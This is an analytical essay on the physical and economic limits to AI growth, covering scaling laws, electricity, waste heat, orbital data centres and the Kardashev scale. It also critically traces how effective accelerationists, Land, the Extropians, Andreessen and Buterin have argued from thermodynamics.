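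Unlike the gas law, the best ratio of training text to parameters depends on how a model is built and trained, and it has continued to change. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the likely effects of limited computation and data, gives 20 tokens of training text per parameter for the 2022 work and 40 for Meta's Llama 3. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. When such a model uses one parameter in 32, the best ratio is about six times higher than for a model that uses all of them.

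Physicists also know why the gas law works and when it should fail. The law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, so it becomes inaccurate in a dense gas. Theorists have proposed explanations for scaling laws, including one that derives the exponent from how many independent ways the data can vary, but none has comparable support. Genewein and colleagues note that the laws have predicted performance very well over a limited range and that simple versions sometimes break down. The newsletter AI Snake Oil makes the same point with older trends. After rising for decades, processor speeds levelled off in the 2000s and airliner speeds in the 1970s, because manufacturers decided that going faster was no longer worth the cost. Neither change could have been predicted from the trend line.

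Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a looser version in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Over a few powers of ten, the formula for loss looks much like a logarithm, because C^(−0.05) is close to 1 − 0.05 ln C when C changes only moderately. But loss is not the same as intelligence, since a small fall in loss can make the difference between a program that runs and one that doesn't. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence in which to state a logarithmic relationship.

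Even if one accepts the logarithm, Altman and Dettmers have an economic disagreement that no scaling law can settle. Both think that each equal step in capability requires multiplying the resources used. Altman adds that the economic value of these steps grows faster than exponentially, so investors will keep paying. Dettmers thinks further progress will soon become unaffordable.

### Electricity, factories and better algorithms

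The bottlenecks that could slow AI within a few years are power plants, chip factories and data. Genewein and colleagues mention that developers are now investing in data centres that draw a gigawatt. Suppose a training run draws one gigawatt today and computation keeps growing fourfold a year, while the energy efficiency of chips doubles every 2.7 years. If training runs stay the same length, a run in five years would draw about 280 gigawatts, more than half of what the United States uses on average. Electricity supply would therefore constrain this trend long before the Landauer limit did.

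At the moment, developers have more trouble getting enough electricity connected in time than paying for it. Chips cost so much more than the electricity to run them that developers can afford to pay well above the usual rate for power.

Suppliers may have good reasons not to expand. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* considers what it would take to spend $2 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. The companies that make turbines, transformers, switchgear and copper wire would have to build new factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. These companies are old, have low profit margins and have lost money in earlier booms. Their caution could hold back AI for years, and so could a shortage of skilled workers. Higher prices and long-term contracts might persuade the companies to build.

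Data could also run short. The number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A run of 10²⁸ operations would therefore need about 260 trillion tokens at 40 tokens per parameter, and over 600 trillion at 240 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Developers can reuse text or generate more, but it isn't clear how well either works at that scale.

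Better algorithms reduce the need for all these things. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the efficiency of recent models improves about sixfold a year, twice their own cautious figure. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the price of reaching a fixed score in reasoning, mathematics and science fell an average of 13-fold a year. Because competition can also lower prices, Genewein and colleagues assume that the underlying cost falls only fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

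Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that forecasts of chip demand confuse the computation AI needs with the computation current methods waste. In a modest example from Hennessy's Stanford slides, a model with 14 billion parameters reaches 98 per cent of the accuracy of one with 32 billion while using a fifth of the energy. Such savings may not reduce total demand, because people may use the more efficient models more often or put the savings towards larger ones.

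If the power available for AI stopped growing, but chips kept improving at their usual rate and algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold a year. A tenfold gain would then take about 20 months, compared with the 12 months that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the present trend. Progress might slow further, because researchers have found better algorithms while the compute they had for experiments was growing rapidly, and nobody knows how many they would have found without that growth.

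## Energy growth, waste heat and the planet's limits

A shortage of power stations could slow AI for some years, but companies can build more of them. The longer-term problem with growth in energy use is waste heat. Almost all the energy people use turns into heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. People use the same physics to argue both for and against growth. Some point out that order lasts only while free energy flows, and conclude that civilisation should use as much energy as it can. Others conclude from the waste heat that growth must stop.

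### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked possible civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a continuous version,

K = (1/10) log₁₀(P / 10⁶ watts),

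where P is the power in use. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts, Type II is 10²⁶ and Type III is 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts), so it scores 0.73 and would need 500 times as much power to reach Type I. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report Kardashev's own calculation that energy use growing at 1 per cent a year would reach Type II in 3,200 years.

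The scale appeals as a measure of progress because it is a single number in physical units that would apply to any species. It also fits recent history. People use about 30 times as much energy as they did in 1800, and they live longer and are much richer. But astronomers have mainly used the scale to classify imaginary civilisations and work out how easily we could detect them. It measures only how much power a civilisation uses, so it can't show what the civilisation achieves or whether a higher rank is better. If engineers doubled the efficiency of every machine on Earth and people used the machines no more than before, K would fall by 0.03.

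### A million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the plan as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

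According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite's solar panels would generate at most 250 kilowatts. A million satellites would therefore generate at most 250 gigawatts, about half the average electricity use of the United States. That would raise humanity's Kardashev score by only 0.0005, and the Sun emits 1.5 quadrillion times as much power as the satellites would generate. The case for the satellites therefore depends on whether they can compute more cheaply than data centres on the ground.

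SpaceX has told investors that AI data centers in space may not be commercially viable. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the warning was among the risks listed in a filing before the company sold shares to the public. US law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail.

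The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. It rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failed disposal of old satellites among the objections. As TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains, the decision mostly covers backup and emergency radio links. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, half the constellation by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040. If SpaceX left the second half until the last two years, it would have to add almost 700 satellites a day.

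### Cooling without air or water

Space is cold, but that does little to cool a computer. A data centre on the ground gives its heat to air or water, which carries it away. A vacuum has nothing to carry heat, so a satellite can lose it only by radiation. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴,

where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and ε is 1 for a perfect emitter and lower for real materials. An engineer who wants to lose more heat must make the radiator larger or hotter.

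According to New Atlas, each Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators, with their edges towards the Sun. If that is the area of one side, they radiate from 220 square metres. At 60 °C (333 K), a perfect emitter radiates about 700 watts per square metre, so the satellite could lose about 150 kilowatts. To lose its peak of 250 kilowatts, it would need about 180 square metres of panel at that temperature, or its existing radiators would have to run at 103 °C. Without a heat pump, the chips would have to be hotter still. Real radiators also emit less than perfect ones and absorb some heat from Earth, so the satellite may have to run below peak power most of the time.

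A one-gigawatt orbital data centre would need about 0.7 square kilometres of double-sided radiator panel at 60 °C. This is physically possible, but operators would have to launch the panels and keep coolant flowing through them. In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office named heat as a significant challenge for orbital data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

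### From 55 gigawatts to a warmer planet

Data centres on Earth used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and almost all of it became heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, over two million times as much. The electricity data centres use grew by 17 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, the time until it equalled 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 terawatts, would be

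t = ln(1,200 / 0.055) / ln 1.17 ≈ 64 years.

Earth's temperature settles where the planet radiates as much energy as it takes in. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature, so 1 per cent more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or 0.7 °C from Earth's average surface temperature of about 288 K. This simple formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, and these would probably at least double the warming. Spread over the planet, 1,200 terawatts is about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam give for the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Another 15 years of growth would multiply the heat by ten, and the formula would give a rise of 7 °C.

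The result depends on where the electricity comes from. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, so all of it is extra heat. A nuclear power station turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and therefore releases about three joules for each joule it delivers. Sunlight, by contrast, mostly turns into heat whether or not anyone uses it first. A solar panel adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat as

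Q = P (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s),

where P is the power the panels absorb, A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet normally reflects and A_s is the fraction that the panels reflect. With A at 0.3 and perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30 per cent of P.

That is a best case, in which the panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Suppose a panel reflects 10 per cent of the light and converts 20 per cent. It adds 1.25 joules of heat for each joule of electricity on pale desert that reflects 35 per cent of the light, and none on dark ground that reflects 10 per cent. Solar power collected in space and beamed down would heat Earth much as fusion does, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet. An orbital data centre avoids this by sending down only information.

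Engineers couldn't avoid the limit by beaming waste heat into space with lasers. The physicist Tom Murphy explains in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* that laser light has low entropy, while waste heat has high entropy. Turning a little of the heat into light would leave most of it as heat.

### Why these are not forecasts

Growth of 17 per cent a year for 64 years would multiply data centres' electricity use by about 22,000. After 38 years, they would use as much energy as the whole world does now. High prices, a lack of customers or a shortage of land would almost certainly slow the growth long before the heat mattered. The timing is also very sensitive to the growth rate. At 5 per cent a year, data centres would take about 205 years to reach 1,200 terawatts, instead of 64. Even if chips became 200 times more efficient, roughly the ceiling estimated for today's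 kind of transistor, and demand for computation didn't rise in response, 17 per cent growth would cancel the saving in 34 years.

Murphy, then a professor at the University of California, San Diego, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Galactic-scale energy* (Resilience, 2011). He started with world energy use of 12 terawatts and let it grow by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century. US energy use has grown faster, by an average of 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. After 275 years, people would need solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency on all the land on Earth. After 400 years they would need perfect panels over the oceans too, and after 1,350 years they would need the Sun's whole output. Fusion wouldn't help, because the heat from using that much energy would make Earth unbearable within a few hundred years. In a 2022 version that starts from 18 terawatts, Earth's surface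 reaches the boiling point of water just after 400 years. Murphy meant to show that energy use can't keep growing as it has. He called his assumptions "deeply flawed", and the university reports that he doesn't regard the result as a prediction.

Balbi and Lingam ask how long any technological species could last on a planet like Earth. Their calculation starts in 1800 and uses two thresholds well below boiling. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse, and at a warming of about 42 °C the planet could begin to lose its water. If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, their temperature formula gives about 960 years from 1800 to the first threshold. This is much longer than Murphy's 400 years, mostly because the growth rate is lower. At Murphy's 2.3 per cent, energy use grows tenfold every century, so the choice of threshold matters little. Starting from today,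 the formula then gives about 270 years to a warming of 6 °C, 370 to 42 °C and 410 to boiling.

Balbi and Lingam also conclude that a species confined to its planet can't get past about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This conflicts with their temperature formula, which gives only 0.6 °C of warming for Earth at 0.9, or 1,000 terawatts. Warming reaches 6 °C at 10,000 terawatts, almost exactly Type I, so the lower ceiling appears to come from a unit error. Even with the higher ceiling, a civilization couldn't reach Type II without leaving Earth.

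Nachtrieb and Smith get a much more alarming result, in which Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. They apply the recent growth rate of data centres, 15 per cent, to all the world's energy use. If they applied it to data centres alone, their method would give just over a century. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) objects that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it boiled. Nachtrieb and Smith describe solar collection in space as the obvious next step if AI's energy use keeps growing. Smith works at Blue Origin, which has its own FCC application pending for orbital data centres, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

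*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers it very unlikely that physical limits, such as the speed of light or the Landauer limit, will prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century, because those limits are so far away. The Landauer limit is indeed far away, but waste heat could matter sooner. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year and energy use on Earth kept pace, waste heat from human activity would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in 16 years. Explosive growth could therefore last for decades only if the economy needed much less energy per unit of output, or if much of the energy use moved off the planet.

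### A physical imperative with a cap

Unlike most writers who use thermodynamics to argue for growth, Zhu and Zhu (2026) also use it to argue for limits in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. They describe the growth of complex systems, including AI, as one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", and argue that halting it would go against the nature of life. But they also want civilisation to keep its total heat output at or below today's level.

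They write the total as

E_total = E_base − E_opt + E_AI,

where E_base is the rate at which people produce heat today, E_opt is the heat that AI saves by making the economy more efficient, and E_AI is the heat from the computing itself. They then describe four possible futures. A month later, in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), they revised all four.

| Future | First version | Revised version |
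|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Without AI's savings, heat grows with the economy until ecosystems collapse | Earth keeps gaining heat at today's rate and crosses a critical threshold in 6.5 years |
| Centrist | People spend the savings on more computing, and heat returns to about today's level | Savings roughly cancel AI's heat, and Earth stays just short of the threshold |
| Environmentalist, later "restorative" | People keep much of the savings, and heat settles below today's level | AI works only on repairing the damage, and Earth starts to lose heat |
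| Accelerationist | Computing expands until heat is just below what Earth can bear | Earth crosses the threshold in four or five years |

The first paper recommends the centrist future, leaning towards the environmentalist one. It rejects the accelerationist future because a civilisation running right at the limit has no margin for a surprise such as a large solar flare. That is a sensible engineering argument, but it undermines the idea that the constructal law is an imperative. Zhu and Zhu use the law to claim that open systems evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, and an imperative to do so would favour the future they reject. If people can choose to cap their heat output, they can also choose to slow AI, and that decision has to depend on the consequences.

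The proposal also assumes that AI will remove more waste than it creates. Zhu and Zhu imagine one joule of computing saving ten joules elsewhere, but offer no data for this ratio. Their best example is shipping, where they say that planning the best routes for the world's 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. If 10,000 kilowatt-hours saved 10,000 tonnes, each joule of computing would save about 11,000 joules of fuel energy. Even if these unsourced figures are right, shipping is an unusually good case because a small calculation steers a very large machine, whereas an AI system that makes a video has no comparable waste to remove.

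They expect the largest savings to come from reducing miscommunication, bureaucracy and war, but nobody has measured how much heat those cause. They argue that the number of links between people in an organisation grows with the square of its size, and they blame middle managers for wasting energy on coordination. But hierarchies exist partly to avoid that problem. Connecting each of 1,000 people to all the others takes 499,500 links, while a hierarchy in which everyone except the head reports to one manager takes 999.

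If the ratio of ten to one is correct today, data centres are saving 550 gigawatts, nearly 3 per cent of the world's energy use, which is not absurd. But the ratio could not hold if their energy use kept growing. At 17 per cent a year, data centres would use 2 terawatts after 23 years, and saving ten times that would mean eliminating all the energy the world uses now. Savings also tend to increase demand. Cheaper shipping, for example, leads people to ship more. Zhu and Zhu accept this point, known as the Jevons paradox, so they rely on governments or markets to enforce the cap.

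The second paper's claim that 1.5 °C of warming is 6.5 years away is much weaker. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Zhu and Zhu estimate that another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would warm the planet by 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial temperature. At the current rate, this would take 6.5 years. Zhu and Zhu call this build-up of heat "un-emitted waste heat", although they concede that carbon emissions are the main cause. All human energy use comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year, only 3 per cent of the imbalance, and data centres' use is less than 0.01 per cent of the imbalance.

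AI's heat would have to average between 200 and 430 terawatts, at least ten times humanity's present energy use, to shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even if AI eliminated all human waste heat, 97 per cent of the imbalance would remain. In this century the effect of data centres on the climate will depend mainly on how much carbon their power stations emit.

Zhu and Zhu also changed their minds about orbital data centres. In their first paper, they support them if they keep more heat off Earth than their launches produce, but in the second they doubt that orbital data centres can grow large enough to help. Launch heat doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. A rocket that burns 1,000 tonnes of methane releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. If it carried 20 satellites that each use 250 kilowatts, they would give off that much heat in space in about four months. This leaves out the energy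 needed to make the satellites, but they should last for years.

### Georgescu-Roegen's entropy argument

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made the classic thermodynamic case against endless growth in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), which Balbi and Lingam cite among works that favour ending or reversing growth. He was concerned more with resources than with heat. An economy takes in low-entropy materials, such as coal and rich ores, and turns them into high-entropy waste. Burning coal spreads its energy through the surroundings as heat, so the same coal can't be burned again. The faster an economy grows, the sooner it uses up its stock of such materials. He later argued that materials also disperse beyond recovery, as when rubber wears off a tyre, so complete recycling is impossible.

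The usual reply is that Earth isn't an isolated system. It receives energy from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 K, and radiates the same amount into space at about 255 K. By Clausius's formula, it sends out over 20 times as much entropy as it takes in. The difference is thousands of times the entropy that people produce by using 20 terawatts. An economy that ran on sunlight could maintain itself for as long as the Sun stayed much as it is.

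Sunlight is also an answer to much of the argument about materials, because the second law permits the recovery of dispersed materials wherever there is enough free energy. At room temperature, gathering a kilogram of copper dispersed to one part in a million takes a minimum of about half a megajoule, roughly the energy in 12 grams of petrol. Real methods would need vastly more energy, and recovering some materials may always be too expensive, but that limit would come from technology and prices rather than the second law.

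Georgescu-Roegen knew that Earth receives sunlight, but he stressed that it arrives at a fixed rate, whereas people can use up coal and ore as fast as they like. The appeal to sunlight therefore refutes the claim that entropy must soon run the economy down. It doesn't refute the claim that energy use can't grow forever, because a constant flow can support a large economy for a very long time but not one whose energy use keeps doubling.

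It is less clear whether the economy itself must stop growing, as Murphy argues. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute between people who think finite resources constrain growth and people who think productivity and substitution can loosen the constraint. If energy use stayed constant while the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, each joule would have to support about 50 times as much output after two centuries. The US economy was more than 50 per cent larger in 2023 than in 2000 but used about the same amount of energy, partly because the country imports goods made with energy used elsewhere. A future economy might get more value from each joule through better medicine, software or entertainment, and the second law does not limit how much people will value those things.

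## How accelerationists came to argue from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationists use thermodynamics to argue for growth, whereas Georgescu-Roegen used it to argue against endless growth. Only some of the accelerationists' ideas come from physics. They got the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence from the English philosopher Nick Land. Land's first book was a study of the French writer Georges Bataille, whose theory of the economy started from sunlight.

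### Bataille's surplus

In *The Accursed Share* (1949), Bataille argued that economists worry too much about scarcity. A household or a firm may be short of resources, but life as a whole receives more energy from the Sun than it needs to survive. Organisms use the surplus to grow and multiply until they fill the available space. After that, the surplus has to go somewhere else. Bataille believed that societies get rid of it through festivals, monuments, religious sacrifice and war, and that people can choose only how to waste it. He hoped that gifts such as the Marshall Plan, the American aid that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, could take the place of another war.

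A physicist friend, Georges Ambrosino, helped Bataille with the book, but its main step, from surplus energy to the need for lavish spending, isn't physics. Plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and most of the rest turns into heat straight away without anyone having to use it up. Grain and money can pile up, but people can store them, share them or work less. Bataille is an odd ancestor for a movement that wants endless growth, because he thought growth must run out of room. Effective accelerationists would answer that growth can continue in space.

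### Land's runaway capitalism

Land published his study of Bataille, *The Thirst for Annihilation*, in 1992, while teaching at the University of Warwick. In the essays that followed, he still saw people as caught in a process larger than themselves, but he explained the process by feedback instead of surplus energy. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Positive feedback makes a change larger. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder. Land thought capitalism worked this way, because firms use their profits to buy better machines, which bring in more profit and help engineers design the next machines.

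In *Machinic Desire* (1993), Nick Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". He seems to have meant that markets and machines have been assembling an intelligence all along, using people as raw material. In *Meltdown* (1994), he called the end point a "technocapital singularity" and predicted that nothing human would make it out of the near future.

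This was a large change from Bataille, who regarded capitalism as unusual in reinvesting its surplus in growth instead of squandering it. Land made that reinvestment the main force in modern history and gave up the idea that people could choose where it led. His account doesn't depend on any thermodynamic law, and positive feedback doesn't guarantee endless acceleration. The feedback howl from a loudspeaker stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power, and machines that improve machines may do so more slowly if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

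Left accelerationists kept Land's enthusiasm for technology but rejected his faith in capitalism. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued in *#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, and that Land had confused speed with progress. They wanted to take over the machinery capitalism had built and direct it through democratic planning. One of their models was Cybersyn, a computer network that Chile's socialist government designed in the early 1970s to manage state-owned factories. In a later book they called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income. Their argument comes from Marx and political economy and does not depend on thermodynamics.

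### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Bell, graduate students in philosophy at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bell had coined the word to mean the opposite of entropy, and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The Extropians' principles included boundless expansion and "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for arrangements that nobody plans, such as market prices.

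Extropy has no formula or unit, and Max More later explained that it was a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish, not a real force. He was right to be modest about it, because a perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy but also no intelligence or vitality.

Effective accelerationists share the Extropians' optimism, trust in markets and ambitions in space. But the Extropians opposed entropy, while Verdon claims that the universe favours whatever produces more of it. Both views can fit an organism, which keeps itself orderly by sending entropy into its surroundings. They still lead to different goals, since someone who wants more order would try to create it with as little waste heat as possible. The Extropians also cared mainly about longer and better lives for individual people, whereas Verdon's movement has no such commitment to preserving the human body. An interest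 in extropy also didn't commit anyone to speeding up AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the Extropians' mailing list, later became one of the best-known people trying to stop the development of superintelligence.

### From driven matter to markets

Verdon was working on secret projects at Google X, the company's research laboratory, when he created the Beff Jezos account. In a July 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he said that he had felt watched and had picked a name that would make people think he worked at Amazon. He met the movement's other founders in live audio discussions on Twitter, and they started to write down what they had discussed. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared in July 2022, presents the physics as the foundation for everything else and sets out its argument in nine steps.

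| Step | Support that Verdon offers |
|---|---|
| Matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings | England's dissipative adaptation |
| Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely | The work of Jarzynski and Crooks |
| Life replicates because more copies use up free energy faster | An inference from the previous step |
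| Intelligence arises because it helps living things find resources | Evolutionary reasoning |
| Consciousness appears when intelligence passes a certain scale | A comparison with phase transitions |
| Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources | Analogy |
| Capitalism is a form of intelligence | Analogy, with a footnote crediting Land |
| Markets with a lot of variety adapt better than central control | Fisher's theorem, from population genetics |
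| People should follow the "will of the universe" | The supposed thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations |

Only the first two steps cite results in physics, and the second overstates them. The exponential in the Crooks relation compares a process with its own reverse. When England and his colleagues compared two possible futures, other factors could outweigh dissipation.

The quantity that grows also changes during the argument. In the second step, matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the last step, civilisations are turning free energy into "utility". In economics, utility means how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, and it doesn't appear in any law of thermodynamics. A library fire turns a lot of free energy into entropy but satisfies almost nobody's preferences. To get from entropy to utility, Verdon would need a separate argument that people's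 preferences are better satisfied as energy use rises.

The step to firms and states has a similar problem. Companies compete for money, not free energy, though they resemble organisms in that they take in resources and can outlast all the people in them. A software company can be worth far more than a steelmaker that uses many times as much energy, so investors evidently don't rank firms by the energy they capture. Calling capitalism an intelligence is more defensible if it means only that prices combine information that no single person has, which Hayek argued in 1945 without using physics.

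The eighth step has a mathematical basis. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, showed that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness. Suppose two kinds of firm each have half of a market, and one kind grows by 10 per cent a year while the other doesn't grow. Average growth starts at 5 per cent and initially rises by 0.25 percentage points a year, because the faster firms gain market share. If the two kinds grew by 20 and −10 per cent instead, average growth would still start at 5 per cent but initially rise by 2.25 points a year.

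This supports Verdon's view that suppressing variety slows adaptation. The theorem applies only if firms keep the traits that made them succeed, and it leaves out changes in the environment, which Verdon gives as the main reason to want variety. Fitness here means only growth, so selection would also favour firms that sell addictive drugs if they grew fastest. The calculation also treats a failed firm as a loss to its owners alone, so it doesn't cover an experiment that could ruin everyone.

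### How Andreessen used it

The notes went viral, and e/acc soon had an audience among investors and founders. Its leaders were still anonymous when they argued with the AI commentator Nathan Labenz in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto named Beff Jezos as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts, and also listed Land.

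Andreessen kept two of the conclusions but dropped most of the physics. He described the market as a form of intelligence that explores and adapts, and credited Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine" that joins technology to markets. He also argued that energy and intelligence should feed each other's growth. But he didn't use dissipative adaptation, and his attitude to nature is almost the opposite of Verdon's. He wrote that people should overcome nature, and boasted that "the lightning works for us". He also reversed Land's position, insisting that the techno-capital machine serves human beings.

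The manifesto is easier to defend without the physics. Energy has helped make people richer, which anyone can check in historical data. But the manifesto's most specific energy goal faces physical limits. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then increase it a thousandfold. Americans use about 9.4 kilowatts each, so eight billion people would then use about 75,000 terawatts. If all of that were new heat released on Earth, it would equal more than 60 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, enough to warm the surface by about 37 °C even without extra greenhouse warming. He would have to move most of the energy use into space or settle for much less.

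Andreessen is still interested in the original argument, and *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discusses the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc. Other supporters liked the movement for different reasons. The investor Joe Lonsdale welcomed it as an antidote to dystopian science fiction and discussed whether it was compatible with religion. Verdon had often used religious language, and *Reason* quotes his claim to be building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității. Când progresul devine dogmă*, published in *Adevărul*, a commentator in Romania criticized accelerationism as a religion and warned that technical progress is not automatically human progress.

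Most accelerationists were probably persuaded by something other than the physics. Verdon told Manifold that he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the AI safety movement because social media rewarded extremes and he wanted to balance public opinion. He claimed victory, at least for the time being, because he considered the Trump administration's AI policy fairly good. He gave no evidence that e/acc had caused the policy, and many companies and politicians had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

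### Verdon's new version

Verdon, whom Forbes had identified as Beff Jezos in December 2023, debated Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on 25 March 2026. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they discussed thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for about 20 minutes before turning to their core disagreement, which was whether anyone can steer acceleration.

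Verdon explained his current framework at more length to Manifold. It is now based mainly on Karl Friston's work on prediction and surprise rather than England's on driven matter. In this version, every system tries to persist, so it has to predict its surroundings and become smarter as they become more complicated. Verdon claims that becoming smarter goes together with capturing more free energy and using it to survive and grow. He measures a civilisation's progress by its place on the Kardashev scale and advises young people to follow the "Kardashev gradient" by choosing whatever work would do most to move civilisation up the scale.

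The new version explains the connection with intelligence better than the old one, because a system that predicts well often has a better chance of surviving. But it links two different quantities, the variational free energy that Friston's agents lower and the thermodynamic free energy that civilisations capture. An agent can lower the first without capturing more of the second. Verdon says he is working on papers with people from Friston's research group, but the link is a conjecture until they show when the two quantities rise and fall together.

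Using less energy can also help something persist. A bacterial spore can survive for years because it has almost shut down. The Kardashev scale also differs from Verdon's other measure of progress, the total intelligence of a civilisation, which he calculates by multiplying its power use by its intelligence per watt. Suppose engineers made all the world's thinking 10,000 times more efficient, the gain Verdon hopes to get from his company's chips. By his formula, this would increase total intelligence as much as raising humanity's power use from 20 terawatts to 200,000, which is more than the sunlight Earth absorbs, but it would leave the Kardashev score at 0.73.

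Land's influence remains strong. Verdon told Manifold that he is "Landian" in believing that capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. He also often uses "hyperstition", a word from the research group Land belonged to at Warwick, for a belief that helps make itself true. Verdon thinks that people who are obsessed with AI disasters make them more likely. He connects this with active inference, in which an agent acts to make the world match its expectations.

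Verdon's claim that beliefs can bring about a disaster fits awkwardly with his claim that nobody has the power to stop progress. If beliefs can do that, they can presumably also change how fast AI develops. The two claims are compatible if people can affect how progress happens but not where it ends up, and Verdon does say that they can avoid unnecessary suffering on the way. But in that case, his physics doesn't address how progress happens, which is what nearly all arguments about AI policy are about.

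Verdon used to want no central government control at all, but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because little information can reach the top of a large system, the top should send back only a few simple decisions, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate. He accepts that some AI regulation may eventually make sense but opposes all current proposals. When the interviewer, the physicist Steve Hsu, suggested keeping the variety and removing only the outcomes that would be terrible for people, Verdon replied that this would also remove the breakthroughs. That isn't always true. Limited liability, for example, caps shareholders' losses without capping their gains.

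### Buterin's alternative

Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology could make the future vastly better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that profit alone won't lead to the right direction. "We need active human intention," he wrote. He proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without concentrating power. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit on d/acc, which had by then grown to include democracy, longevity and decentralised AI.

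Buterin's case depends on having a reliable way to tell defensive technologies from dangerous ones, not on thermodynamics. Telling them apart can be difficult, since a program that finds security holes is useful both to the people who fix them and to the people who exploit them.

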